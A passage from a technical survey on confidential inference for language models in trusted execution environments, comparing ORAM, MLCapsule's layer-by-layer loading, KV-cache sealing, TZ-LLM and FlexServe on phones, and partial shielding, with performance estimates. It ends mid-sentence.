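InvisiPage, which Aga and Narayanasamy proposed in 2019, applies oblivious RAM (ORAM) to page swapping. The host stores the encrypted pages but can't tell which one the enclave is fetching. Shuffling the stored pages doesn't hide the accesses by itself, because an ordinary page table still shows the host where each page goes when it returns to memory. Orenbach and colleagues list InvisiPage among the designs that give an enclave its own page tables, and say that adding such a design to SGX would require substantial changes to the processor.

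Path ORAM would be too slow if a whole language model had to pass through protected memory for each token. Llama 2 7B's 3.29 million pages need a tree with 21 levels, so the system would read 84 pages and write 84 pages for every page the program requests, or 2.3 TB per token. At 100 GB per second, moving that data would take 23 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds to read the weights once without ORAM. At the speed of ordinary SGX swapping, a token would take about 46 minutes, compared with 33 seconds without ORAM. A design with its own encryption hardware would take between 23 seconds and 46 minutes per token.

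For a dense model, all this work would hide almost nothing, because the order of the pages doesn't depend on the text.

Expert routing depends on the text, but ORAM doesn't help here either. With 256 experts in a layer, a path has seven levels and 28 slots. Each fetch reads and rewrites a whole path, so fetching eight experts would move 448 expert-sized blocks, while reading all the experts would move only 256. For the 11,008 feed-forward neurons in each layer of Llama 2 7B, ORAM would move less data than a full read only if fewer than 1% of the neurons were active. ORAM works well when a program needs very few items from a large table, as in an embedding lookup. None of these methods protects mixture-of-experts models with low overhead.

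### Protecting the steps that depend on the text

An operator with a dense model and a current server can therefore keep all the weights in protected memory and rewrite a small part of the software. The tokenizer can run on the user's device or use an oblivious map. The embedding lookup can use a full scan, a matrix multiplication or Circuit ORAM.

The program also has to choose each output token without revealing it. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the simplest method is to pick the token with the highest score. Umar and colleagues made this step oblivious by reading all the scores in a fixed order, which added less than 0.4% to the total time. Many services instead pick at random among the most likely tokens, often after sorting them, and would need an oblivious version of that process. If the server converts the output tokens back into text, that lookup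 also needs protection.

Of the defences described here, only the embedding methods have results from a complete language model running in a TEE, and that model was small. Umar and colleagues do not try to hide the length of the prompt or answer, so an operator who wants to hide those lengths has to pad both.

Rewriting these steps also protects the text when the weights don't fit in protected memory. A full scan touches every page of the embedding table in the same order, so it reveals nothing about the token even if the host swaps in all 64,000 pages. At 10 microseconds per fault, this adds 0.64 seconds per token to the 33 seconds Llama 2 7B needs to swap in its other weights. Swapping a dense model can therefore be reasonably private, but it is still far too slow to use.

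## MLCapsule: loading the model into the enclave one layer at a time

A program can avoid page swapping by loading the weights itself. It leaves the encrypted model outside the enclave, loads one layer, uses it, and frees the space for the next. MLCapsule, which Hanzlik and colleagues first described in 2018 and presented at a workshop in 2021, works this way. It ran two image classifiers at roughly half to two thirds of their normal speed on a processor with 90 MB of usable protected memory. A language model with 7 billion parameters would need about 39 seconds per output token on the same processor, by the estimate below.

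### Offline use without giving the model away

Companies that sell access to a model usually run it on their own servers, so customers have to send them their data. If a company sent customers the model instead, they could copy it or use it without paying. With MLCapsule, the customer receives the model in a form that only an enclave on her computer can read. Her data stays on that computer, and she can use the model without a network connection.

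In MLCapsule, the user runs the enclave on her own machine, and the enclave protects the model's weights from her. Her data is safe from the model's owner because she can read the enclave's code before running it and check that it sends nothing out. Hanzlik and colleagues treat the model's architecture as public and only its weights and biases as secret.

The setup phase needs a connection and happens once:

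1. The user downloads the enclave's code from the owner, along with a small application that starts the enclave. She can also write this application herself.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. It keeps the decryption key and includes the encryption key in its attestation.
3. The owner checks the attestation, encrypts the weights with the enclave's key and sends them.
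4. The enclave decrypts the weights and seals them, and the application stores the sealed data on the user's disk.

To classify an image, the application starts the enclave and passes it the image. For each layer, the enclave allocates memory, copies in the sealed weights, unseals them, computes the layer's output and frees the memory. After the last layer it returns the result.

The enclave can also enforce payment by counting queries in its sealed state and no longer answering once the user has made the number she paid for. But sealing does not ensure that the state is current, so a user could save the sealed file before her first query, use up her allowance, and then restore the old file. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that SGX allows such rollback attacks and cite two remedies from other researchers, hardware counters and a distributed software system. The user could not get around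 the limit by starting a new enclave, because the owner sends each user the weights only once. In another variant, the owner signs a hash of each input, and the enclave answers only if the signature is valid. This lets the owner bill by the query without seeing the input, but the user has to be online.

### What the security proof covers

Hanzlik and colleagues prove that a user learns no more about the weights from MLCapsule than she would from an ordinary online service. They imagine an attacker who receives either the real system or a fake one in which the encrypted file contains only a zero and the answers come directly from the model. If the attacker cannot tell which system she has, the encrypted file and the enclave have given her no information beyond the answers.

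The argument turns the real system into the fake one in small steps:

- The attacker cannot forge an attestation, so the key that the owner uses must come from a genuine enclave.
- The enclave gives the same answers as the model, so taking the answers directly from the model changes nothing she can see.
- She does not have the decryption key, so she cannot distinguish the encrypted weights from an encrypted zero.

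The proof therefore depends on attestation that nobody can forge and on encryption that hides its contents. Hanzlik and colleagues state that the proof does not cover side channels, such as timing. It also doesn't cover attacks that need only ordinary queries, such as training a copy of the model on its answers. For these attacks, Hanzlik and colleagues suggest checking for suspicious queries inside the enclave.

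Excluding side channels is a serious limitation here, because the user controls the operating system and can observe the enclave for as long as she likes. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers sealed weights from an SGX enclave under these conditions, by single-stepping the enclave and tracking its page accesses. Hanzlik and colleagues argue that a knowledgeable programmer can prevent such attacks by writing data-oblivious code. Later versions of their paper warn against using the SGX processors of the time, because of the Foreshadow attack.

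The proof also describes the enclave as a single program that decrypts the whole model and returns only the final result. A layer-by-layer implementation has to keep the results between layers inside the enclave to match this description. A dense layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, so a user who could choose the input and read the output could copy the weights. An input with a one in the first position and zeros elsewhere would return the first row of the matrix plus the bias, and an all-zero input would return the bias alone. About 4,100 such inputs would be enough to copy a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

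### The measurements

Hanzlik and colleagues tested the design on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700 processor at 3.4 GHz. They wrote it in C++, starting from the code of an earlier system, Slalom, and averaged each result over 100 runs. Each MLCapsule time covers allocating memory, copying, unsealing, computing and freeing.

The largest dense layer had a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of four-byte weights, which takes 64 MiB. The first implementation also needed a 64 MiB buffer for the sealed copy, so the total exceeded the 90 MB limit and the layer took 1 second. The researchers then sealed the weights in 2 MB chunks. The enclave could copy in and unseal one chunk at a time, so it needed only about 4 MB beyond the matrix, and the layer's time fell to 0.097 seconds.

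Hanzlik and colleagues attribute the 90 MB limit to a lack of "SGX support for memory swapping", which is misleading because SGX did support swapping. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (Truong, Gallagher and colleagues, 2021) points this out. Linux could therefore swap out the excess, though this slowed execution. This is probably why the first implementation could finish, but ten times more slowly. The extra 0.9 seconds comes to about 28 microseconds for each page of the two 64 MiB areas.

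The next table gives times for dense layers with compiler optimization. The last column, calculated from the others, is the size of the weights divided by the time that MLCapsule adds.

| Matrix | Weights | Ordinary layer | MLCapsule layer | Slowdown | Loading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.26 MB | 0.020 ms | 0.234 ms | 12 times | 1.2 GB/s |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4.2 MB | 0.244 ms | 4.035 ms | 17 times | 1.1 GB/s |
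| 2,048 × 2,048 | 16.8 MB | 1.090 ms | 26.940 ms | 25 times | 0.65 GB/s |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 67.1 MB | 4.648 ms | 96.823 ms | 21 times | 0.73 GB/s |

Without compiler optimization, dense layers were only about three times slower in MLCapsule than outside it. For the largest matrix, the ordinary layer took 40.8 ms and the MLCapsule layer 128.4 ms. Hanzlik and colleagues suspect that the compiler is better at optimizing code without calls to SGX libraries. The added time fits this explanation, since it was 88 ms without optimization and 92 ms with it. Optimization therefore sped up the multiplication but not the loading. Inference programs used in practice are optimized, so the larger slowdown measured with optimization is the relevant one.

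Two misprints in the paper can confuse readers. The first version swaps the labels of the last two columns in its table of dense layers, so optimization seems to make ordinary layers slower. A later version corrects this. The text of the workshop version gives the improved time for the largest matrix as 0.097 ms, but its table has the correct 96.8 ms.

Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, slowed down much less, typically taking about 1.2 times as long in MLCapsule. The complete VGG-16 network took 1,145 ms instead of 736 ms, or 1.55 times as long. MobileNet, a smaller network, took 427 ms instead of 197 ms, or 2.16 times as long.

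The VGG-16 result is hard to reconcile with the dense-layer results. According to Truong and colleagues, the weights of VGG-16's three dense layers take 392, 64 and 16 MB. Loading them at 0.73 GB per second would take almost 0.7 seconds, but the whole network ran only 0.41 seconds slower in MLCapsule. The largest layer's weights also would not fit into 90 MB of enclave memory. The separate tests of dense layers are therefore a better basis for estimates about language models.

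### Why convolutions fare better than dense layers

The slowdown depends mainly on how often the program uses each weight after loading it. A convolution applies the same filter at every position in an image. On a 28 by 28 grid, it uses each weight 784 times, so the arithmetic takes much longer than the loading. A dense layer with a single input uses each weight once.

The table compares layers from the tests. The convolutions have 3 by 3 filters and equal numbers of input and output channels, which gives the sizes in the third column.

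| Layer | Uses of each weight | Weights | Ordinary | MLCapsule | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 512 channels, 28 × 28 | 784 | 9.4 MB | 51 ms | 61 ms | 1.2 times |
| Convolution, 512 channels, 14 × 14 | 196 | 9.4 MB | 13 ms | 30 ms | 2.3 times |
| Dense, 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 67.1 MB | 4.6 ms | 96.8 ms | 21 times |

The two convolutions have filters of the same size, and MLCapsule added 10 ms to one and 17 ms to the other. The convolution on the smaller grid needs only a quarter of the arithmetic, so a similar loading time slows it down proportionally more.

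Truong and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran VGG-16 in SGX enclaves with 28 to 168 MB of protected memory on a Xeon E-2288G and relied on page swapping for loading. One convolution took 17.9 seconds in the smallest enclave because the program kept evicting data it needed again. Processing the image in strips cut this to 0.4 seconds in an enclave of the same size.

No such rearrangement helps the dense layers. The largest took 0.03 seconds outside an enclave and between 0.99 and 1.21 seconds inside, and six times as much protected memory made no difference. The program needs each page of weights once, so it has to load every page once, whatever the order. The measurements work out to about 11 microseconds per page, close to the 10 microseconds assumed for page swapping earlier. Only reducing the amount of data helped, and storing the weights at half the size roughly halved the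 time.

Decoding resembles the dense case because the model uses each weight only once per output token. The enclave has to free each layer's weights to make room for the other layers before it needs them again for the next token.

### An estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model

The largest dense layer in the tests is the same size as an attention matrix in Llama 2 7B, so its time can be scaled up to estimate that model's time. The estimate is an extrapolation, because Hanzlik and colleagues did not test a language model.

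Llama 2 7B has 6.74 billion parameters, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million, so the model has as many parameters as about 402 such matrices. At 0.0968 seconds per matrix, one pass through the model takes 39 seconds, of which only about 2 are arithmetic. Each output token needs a full pass, so a 200-token answer would take more than two hours.

The tests used four-byte weights. With two-byte weights, the loading time would halve and a token would take about 20 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for page swapping at the same precision. Layer-by-layer loading avoids the page faults and never writes unchanged weights back out, but it still has to copy and decrypt every weight for every token.

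The estimate could be too high, because smaller matrices loaded faster. At the speeds measured for 512 by 512 and 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, the four-byte model would take 22 to 26 seconds per token. But the researchers ran each layer 100 times, so a small matrix may have stayed in the processor's cache between runs, and a language model is far too large to fit there. The estimate also leaves out the KV cache, which would add to the time.

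### A lower bound for any system that reloads the weights

The same reasoning gives a minimum time for newer hardware. If *B* bytes of weights have to enter protected memory for each pass, and the system can copy and decrypt *r* bytes per second, then

*time per pass* ≥ *B* ÷ *r*

*LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on running language models on small devices, uses a similar term for models that do not fit in ordinary memory. It divides the bytes read from storage by the storage's speed and adds the result to the time for the rest of the pass.

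Wang and colleagues report recent rates for both steps on the phone-class board they used to test TZ-LLM. Decrypting 8 GB of weights took 0.9 seconds, or 8.9 GB per second, and the board could read its flash storage at 2 GB per second. The table applies these rates to Llama 2 7B. For comparison, the last row shows a server that holds the whole model in protected memory and reads it at 100 GB per second.

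| What limits the loading | Rate | 16-bit weights | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and unsealing in MLCapsule | 0.73 GB/s | 18.5 s per token | 9.3 s | 4.6 s |
| Reading flash storage | 2 GB/s | 6.7 s | 3.4 s | 1.7 s |
| Decryption on a recent board | 8.9 GB/s | 1.5 s | 0.76 s | 0.38 s |
| No reloading | 100 GB/s | 0.13 s | 0.07 s | 0.03 s |

Decryption has become much faster since MLCapsule. A 4-bit model could now produce two or three tokens per second if its encrypted weights were already in ordinary memory, which might be acceptable for a single patient user. But reloading the layers would still be more than ten times slower than keeping the model in protected memory. On current servers with enough protected memory, Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 10% from SGX and TDX.

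These figures assume that the slowest step determines the total time. If a system waits for the data to arrive before decrypting it, the loading and decryption times are added together. *Tessera* (2026), a hardware design for decrypting weights on the way to the processor, calculates that this waiting would limit throughput to 72% of the hardware's maximum on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier. Systems that overlap loading with computation avoid part of the delay, but each pass still takes at least as long as loading the weights.

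### Sharing one load among many tokens

The lower bound on loading time applies to each pass through the model, however many tokens the pass processes. For a pass over *n* tokens, the bound per token is therefore *B* ÷ (*r* × *n*). A dense layer uses each weight *n* times in such a pass, much like a convolution on a grid with *n* positions.

On the MLCapsule computer, loading Llama 2 7B with four-byte weights would take 37 seconds whether the prompt had one token or 500. The convolution tests correspond to about 35 billion multiplications per second. At that speed, the arithmetic for 500 tokens would take about 94 seconds, not counting attention, so loading would make prefill take only 1.4 times as long. Loading and arithmetic would take equally long at about 200 tokens.

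Wang and colleagues measured this effect on their board, loading the weights once at the start of each request. With a 512-token prompt, the first token took only 13% to 19% longer than when the weights were already in unprotected memory. With shorter prompts, it took up to 8.5 times as long. TZ-LLM then keeps the weights in protected memory while it decodes, which a 90 MB enclave cannot do.

During decoding, only batching can spread the loading time over several tokens. With eight conversations batched on the MLCapsule computer, the average time would fall to about 5 seconds per output token, although each user would still wait 39 seconds for their next token. But MLCapsule runs on one person's computer, where there may be no other users' conversations to batch.

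*Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) includes a more favourable case, a small neural network with 34 MB of weights. The model fits inside the enclave, so the program loads it once for all 392 test inputs. Without the paper's added protections, loading took about 2% of the combined loading and inference time.

### Matrices larger than the enclave

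MLCapsule's 2 MB chunks shrink the buffer for the sealed data, but the enclave still allocates memory for the whole decrypted matrix. In Llama 2 7B at 16 bits, one feed-forward matrix would fill the 90 MB enclave, and the matrix that produces the output scores is almost three times as large.

The enclave can avoid holding a whole matrix in memory by multiplying one piece at a time. A 2 MiB chunk of 16-bit weights holds 256 rows of a matrix that is 4,096 wide. The enclave multiplies these rows by the matching 256 entries of the input vector, adds the result to a running total, and reuses the space for the next chunk. This takes only a few megabytes of memory, however large the matrix is. The owner has to seal each chunk separately so that the enclave can check it before using it.

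Splitting a matrix doesn't reduce the number of bytes to decrypt. In a test outside an enclave, the library for *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for encrypted models, took 0.375 seconds to open an encrypted matrix of 151,936 by 1,024 numbers for the first time. Opening it again took 0.091 seconds because the library had kept the decrypted copy. An enclave that frees each piece after use has to decrypt it again for every token.

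### Keeping the KV cache private and fresh

An image classifier can discard its intermediate results once it has produced an answer, so MLCapsule only had to load weights into the enclave. A language model also has to keep its KV cache. Llama 2 7B's cache would fill a 90 MB enclave after about 170 tokens, even with nothing else inside. For longer conversations, the enclave has to seal parts of the cache and store them outside.

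Most of the work is reading the cache back, which in a full conversation of 4,096 tokens means reading 2 GiB for each new token. This adds 2.9 seconds per token at the MLCapsule computer's loading rate and 0.24 seconds at the decryption rate of Wang and colleagues' board. The time also depends heavily on the software. In a deliberately pessimistic test, *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) measured about 3 seconds per gigabyte for ordinary AES encryption of a KV cache, which would be 6.5 seconds for this one.

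*PipeLLM* (2024), a system for language models on confidential GPUs, relies on programs not changing a KV cache while it is swapped out. The enclave can therefore seal each part of the cache once and read the same copy many times, so writing adds less overhead than reading.

The enclave also needs to check that each sealed piece is fresh. If the host returned an old piece instead of the right one, the model would continue from text outside the conversation. If several users shared the enclave and its key, one user's text could influence another's answer. In MLCapsule's setting, a user could combine pieces from different conversations and see how the model responds to a state that no real prompt would produce. An online service would not allow this, so the security proof's comparison with such a service would no longer hold.

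The enclave doesn't need a version number for every page to stop the host from returning old data, because finished parts of the cache never change. It could create a new key for each conversation and divide the cache into blocks of 16 tokens. It would keep the newest block, at most 8 MiB across all layers, inside the enclave and seal it only when full. The authentication tag would also cover the layer number and the block's position. Only one valid block would then exist for each layer and position, so the host would have no older version to return. If the user edited an earlier message, the enclave would need a new key for the blocks from that point on.

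This works only while the enclave keeps running. To resume a conversation after a restart, the enclave has to seal the key and the conversation's length on the user's disk. The host can then restore an older but complete state, as with the payment counter. Preventing that requires a counter the host cannot roll back. An application that doesn't need to resume conversations can avoid the problem by never storing the key.

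## Later systems that load weights as they are needed

MLCapsule's layer-by-layer loading is too slow for a language model because the enclave has to load every weight again for each output token. Several later systems reduced the overhead of loading for image classifiers, which need only one pass through the model. TZ-LLM adapted loading to language models by loading the weights once per request and keeping them in protected memory until the answer is complete. On its test board, it decoded at most 5% more slowly than an unprotected version.

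### Smaller working sets for image models

The earliest improvements reduced the memory needed for a single layer. To compute a convolution quickly, many programs first copy the image into a larger matrix where each value can appear nine times. This matrix takes 123 MB for one layer of VGG-16. Truong and colleagues found that their software, Darknet, read the whole matrix again for every row of the output. In a 28 MB enclave, this caused about 1.86 million page evictions.

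They addressed this by processing the layer in strips, as mentioned earlier, a method they call y-plane partitioning. The program expands one strip, computes its output and reuses the memory for the next. Evictions for the layer fell to 8,270. Together with smaller dense weights, this cut the time for the whole network from 84.6 to 3.5 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds outside the enclave.

Y-plane partitioning has to keep all of a layer's weights in the enclave. Occlumency, an SGX framework from 2019, splits a layer by channel, so it can divide the weights but has to keep the whole output in the enclave. Truong and colleagues compared both methods on an enlarged VGG-16. To avoid thrashing, y-plane partitioning needed at least 68 MB and channel partitioning needed at least 50 MB. When each layer used the better method, 28 MB was enough.

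Vessels, another SGX system, saves memory by reusing one pool across layers. It works out in advance which intermediate results the program still needs and places them all in that pool. According to Truong and colleagues, the largest layers determine the pool's size.

Language models gain less from these ideas. During prefill, a program can use each chunk of a matrix for every token in the prompt before it loads the next chunk, but when decoding for a single user, it can use each chunk for only one token at a time. A memory pool saves little memory because activations are small and the KV cache has to be kept from one token to the next.

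### InferONNX

In *InferONNX*, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis describe a service that divides a whole model into pieces that fit in the EPC. It accepts models in ONNX, a common file format, so model owners don't have to write enclave code. On the SGX processor used in the paper, the software takes 59 MB of the roughly 100 MB available, which leaves about 41 MB for the model.

To choose the pieces, the researchers first measure how much each operation slows down inside SGX. They then go through the model from the last operation to the first, adding operations to a piece until one more would make the piece too large for the EPC. Each operation that slows down at least twelvefold gets its own piece. During inference, the enclave loads each encrypted piece from disk, decrypts it, runs it, and passes the output to the next piece.

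They tested this on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-7700 processor and eight image models, from SqueezeNet (4.8 MB, 3 pieces) to EfficientNet V2 (451 MB, 77 pieces). The table gives the speedup over loading the entire model from disk for each request.

| Model | Size on disk | Pieces | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V2 | 13.5 MB | 6 | About none |
| DenseNet121 | 31.2 MB | 31 | 1.46 times |
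| Inception V3 | 90.9 MB | 23 | 2.64 times |
| EfficientNet V2 | 451 MB | 77 | 4.04 times |

The comparison makes partitioning look better than it is, because loading an entire large model from disk took at least 3.84 times as long as running a copy already loaded into the enclave. For Inception V3, the partitioned version must therefore have taken over 1.4 times as long as the preloaded copy, even though SGX had to swap the preloaded copy's pages.

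All these tests used the small EPC of early SGX. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis leave open whether newer versions of SGX would improve performance enough to justify their weaker protection against physical attacks. There is little reason to divide a model that fits entirely in the EPC.

InferONNX could not run Llama 2 7B at 16 bits without thrashing on its test machine. It cannot split a single operation, and one feed-forward matrix takes more than twice the available space. Even if the matrices were split, the enclave would have to load more than 300 pieces for every output token.

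### Why a phone cannot set the memory aside

TrustZone software traditionally needed very little memory. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) reports that OP-TEE, a widely used operating system for the secure world, fixed the amount of secure memory when developers built the system and limited each application to about 7 MB. It therefore proposed dividing image models into pieces. An 8-bit Llama-3-8B needs more than a thousand times the memory that OP-TEE allowed each application.

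Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB just after it started, which leaves too little to reserve 8 GB permanently. They also found that a database's throughput on a 16 GB development board fell by 43% when the secure world kept 8 GB for a language model.

Taking the memory only when a user sends a prompt is slow because TrustZone needs contiguous memory. Its memory controller protects at most eight regions and checks physical addresses, so page tables cannot make scattered pages count as one region.

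Linux can free a long, unbroken stretch of memory with its Contiguous Memory Allocator (CMA), which sets aside an area that holds only movable data. When the secure world needs the area, Linux copies each occupied page elsewhere and updates the page tables. Wang and colleagues timed a simple design that frees memory this way for every request, running Llama-3-8B on the CPU with a 512-token prompt.

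| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the inference program and prepare the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
| Allocate memory for the KV cache and activations | 0.2 s |
| Clear 8.1 GB of contiguous memory for the weights | 4.2 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | 4.1 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
| Process the prompt | 164.6 s |

The user therefore waits almost three minutes for the first token. TZ-LLM shortens nearly every step. For example, it saves the prepared state of the inference program and restores it instead of rebuilding the tokenizer.

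### Growing and shrinking the secure region

TZ-LLM extends protected memory in blocks as it loads the weights:

1. The secure world requests a block. Linux clears the space directly after the existing region and returns its address, and the secure world checks that the two are adjacent.
2. Linux reads encrypted weights from storage into the block. The block is still unprotected, but Linux sees only encrypted data.
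3. The secure world extends the protected region over the block, which shuts Linux out.
4. The secure world checks and decrypts the weights.

Reading the file straight into its final location avoids a temporary buffer and an extra copy. The decrypted weights exist only in protected memory, because the system decrypts them after it protects the block.

When the answer is finished, the secure world can erase blocks and return them to Linux, starting from the end of the region so that the remaining memory stays contiguous. It releases the last layers first and keeps the early layers in memory until Linux needs the space. Computation for the next request can start with those early layers while the others load. TZ-LLM keeps the KV cache, activations and other data in a second region, where the cache can grow at the end.

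### Overlapping loading with computation

Because a dense model always uses its layers in the same order, TZ-LLM can prepare later layers while it computes earlier ones. At a given moment, the phone's neural processor might be computing layer 1 while the main processor decrypts layer 2 and the storage device reads layer 3. If the steps overlapped perfectly, the slowest resource would determine the wait:

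*time to first token* ≥ the largest of (*storage time*, *main processor time*, *computation time*)

The time to first token is how long the user waits between sending a prompt and seeing the start of the answer. Main processor time includes clearing memory, decryption and the processor's share of the computation. Computation time covers the work of both processors on the model itself.

For Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues report that the neural processor makes prefill 12.5 times faster, which would reduce the 164.6 seconds above to about 13 seconds. Clearing memory, reading the weights, decrypting them and computing would take about 22 seconds in total if the system did them one after another. If these steps overlapped perfectly, the total could approach 13 seconds.

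The main difficulty is that memory clearing, decryption and part of the computation all compete for the main processor. TZ-LLM gives priority to computation that is ready to run. If none is ready, it prepares the weights for the earliest layer still waiting. It also divides memory clearing and decryption into small pieces, so urgent computation doesn't wait for a long job.

Overlapping the steps reduced the time to first token by up to 31.7%, and interrupting long jobs reduced it by up to another 16.2%. When a fifth of the weights were already in memory, Wang and colleagues measured times to first token within about 10% of the theoretical minimum.

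### Sharing the neural processor

Phones often have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. Ordinary apps use it for tasks such as recognizing objects in photos, so phone makers usually assign it to the normal world. TZ-LLM has to temporarily use the NPU for protected computation without letting Linux read the data.

TZ-LLM splits the work of the NPU's driver, the software that operates the device, between Linux and the secure world. The Linux driver handles scheduling and power management, while about 1,000 lines of code in the secure world start jobs and handle their completion. A second full driver in the secure world would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code that users have to trust, and reinitializing the driver after each switch would take 32 milliseconds.

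For each protected job, the secure world gives Linux an empty placeholder to schedule alongside jobs from ordinary apps. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure world takes control of the NPU and blocks Linux's access to it. It then waits for any earlier job to finish before letting the NPU read protected memory, because an ordinary job still running on the NPU could otherwise copy out the weights. The secure world also numbers its jobs so that Linux cannot run them twice or in the wrong order, though Linux can still delay them. Sharing the NPU this way accounted for 1.6% to 2.7% of the time to first token.

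### TZ-LLM's results

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, 16 GB of memory and an NPU. They ran four models with 8-bit weights: TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-3.8B and Llama-3-8B. The weights took up 1.0 to 7.9 GB. They also ran another program that filled much of the remaining memory, to make it harder to clear space.

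The TZ-LLM paper compares its system with the simple TrustZone design described above and with two unprotected versions that also used the NPU. One unprotected version loaded its weights from storage for each request, overlapping the steps as TZ-LLM does, while the other already had them in memory. The ranges cover all four models, and those for time to first token also cover prompts of 32, 128 and 512 tokens.

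| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple TrustZone design | 77% to 91% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% higher |
| Unprotected, weights loaded from storage | 2.5% to 55.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% lower |
| Unprotected, weights already in memory | 13% longer to 8.5 times as long | 1.3% to 4.9% lower |

Much of the improvement over the simple design comes from the NPU, which by itself cut the time to first token by up to 87%. The second row is a better measure of the delay that protection adds. That delay was largest with 128-token prompts, at 22% to 55%, because the main processor was the bottleneck. Reading from storage took longest with 32 tokens, and computation took longest with 512. In both cases, much of the other work overlapped with the longest step.

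In real tasks, loading weights as needed delayed the first token much more for short prompts than for long ones. On short chat prompts, the first token took 2.5 to 3.7 times as long as with weights already in memory, but it took only 8% to 21% longer on the longer prompts for summarizing chats or operating apps.

These figures are relative, and the actual waits can be long. For Llama-3-8B with a 512-token prompt, the figures imply a wait of roughly 15 seconds before the first token. Most of that time is computation, so a faster NPU would shorten the wait, but loading would then become the bottleneck more often.

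TZ-LLM still lets Linux see the sizes of the model's matrices and how long protected jobs take, which may reveal the model's architecture. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker with physical access to the memory chips could read the weights. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model.

### Loading once per request or once per token

If loading a model takes *L* seconds and an answer has *T* tokens, a system that loads the weights once per request adds *L* ÷ *T* seconds per output token, while one that reloads them for every token adds *L*. Reading Llama-3-8B from storage took 4.1 seconds on the test board. For a 200-token answer, loading once adds about 0.02 seconds per token, while reloading for every token would add 4.1 seconds per token, or more than 13 minutes in total. Batching would reduce the loading time per token, but a phone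 usually serves one person.

Loading the weights once works only if they all fit in protected memory together. During an answer, TZ-LLM needs as much protected memory as a system that reserves it permanently, but the phone has to give up that memory for less time. TZ-LLM would therefore not help on an early SGX processor, where no more than about 90 MB of protected memory is available.

Even a moderate memory shortage would slow decoding considerably. If a phone had 6 GB of memory available for 8 GB of weights, the system could keep 6 GB in memory and reload the other 2 GB for each token. At the board's storage speed of 2 GB per second, this would add a second per token. Wang and colleagues leave combining TZ-LLM with this kind of swapping to future work.

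### Protecting scattered pages

FlexServe, which Wu and colleagues describe as a faster alternative to TZ-LLM's approach, doesn't need protected memory to be contiguous. A small hypervisor controls a second set of page tables that limits which physical pages Linux can reach. To protect a page, the hypervisor removes it from these tables, and the secure world then uses it for weights or the KV cache. The hypervisor also has to stop devices with direct memory access from reaching protected pages, because they don't go through these tables.

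On a 16 GB board with the same NPU computing power as TZ-LLM's, FlexServe allocated 8 GB in 0.57 seconds, while CMA took 6.44 seconds with 8 GB of memory already in use. When Linux runs short of memory, it can request pages back from FlexServe. FlexServe erases weights before returning their pages, since it can load them again, but it encrypts and saves any KV cache data first.

Wu and colleagues tested 8-bit models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Without cached weights, FlexServe produced the first token 1.43 to 2.42 times as fast as a TrustZone design with CMA, overlapped loading and the NPU. This advantage almost disappeared when the rest of the memory was free, because CMA then had little to move. FlexServe decoded an average of 3% more slowly than an unprotected version.

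The FlexServe tests did not include TZ-LLM itself. Wang and colleagues cleared 3.8 GB per second with four threads, about three times the rate of CMA in the FlexServe tests. FlexServe's lead over TZ-LLM may therefore be smaller than its lead over the design it was tested against.

Wang and colleagues had considered a second set of page tables and rejected it because it slows ordinary apps whenever it is active. They measured an average slowdown of 2.0% and a maximum of 9.8%, while Wu and colleagues measured an average of 2.5% in different tests. FlexServe can turn the tables off when nobody has used a protected model for some time, and turn them on again in about 3 milliseconds. But turning them off also removes the protection, so the system has to erase any weights it has kept in the protected pages. A phone therefore has to choose between keeping the weights to save loading time and turning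 the tables off to remove the slowdown.

With faster allocation, reading from storage becomes the main delay for short prompts. On Wu and colleagues' board, reading 8 GB took 3.3 seconds, while processing a 128-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B took 2.8 seconds. Decrypting the weights during prompt processing slowed the processing by 18%. Some phones have hardware that decrypts data as it is read from storage, which would avoid this slowdown, but the test board did not.

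### Neural processors with their own memory

Some NPUs are separate cards with their own memory, and encrypted data can't simply be copied to them. Peng, Yang and colleagues explain in *SecNPU* that the encryption and authentication tags depend on the data's physical address, which changes when the data moves to the card. Existing designs therefore have to generate the security data again. In the paper's analysis, this preparation took 60% to 75% of the time to first token.

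SecNPU keeps a table that links the new addresses to the old ones, so the original tags stay valid. It transfers the tags while the NPU is processing the prompt and postpones checking them. In simulation, this made secure startup 1.61 times as fast as in a design that regenerates the tags. SecNPU requires changes to the NPU hardware, so existing devices cannot use it.

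## Keeping only part of the model in the enclave

Partial shielding keeps some of a model's weights or operations in the TEE and runs the rest outside it, usually on an untrusted GPU. The enclave may then need only tens or hundreds of megabytes of protected memory, so even a large model can run without swapping. A GPU also multiplies matrices much faster than an enclave can.

Some of these designs hide the user's prompt from the host, some hide the model owner's weights, and some only check that the GPU returned the right answer. Few do all three. For example, a hospital that chose a design made to protect weights might still expose its prompts.

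### Masking one matrix product

Many designs build on a technique from Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, which hides the user's input and checks the GPU's work. For an input vector *x* and a weight matrix *W*, the enclave obtains *xW* as follows:

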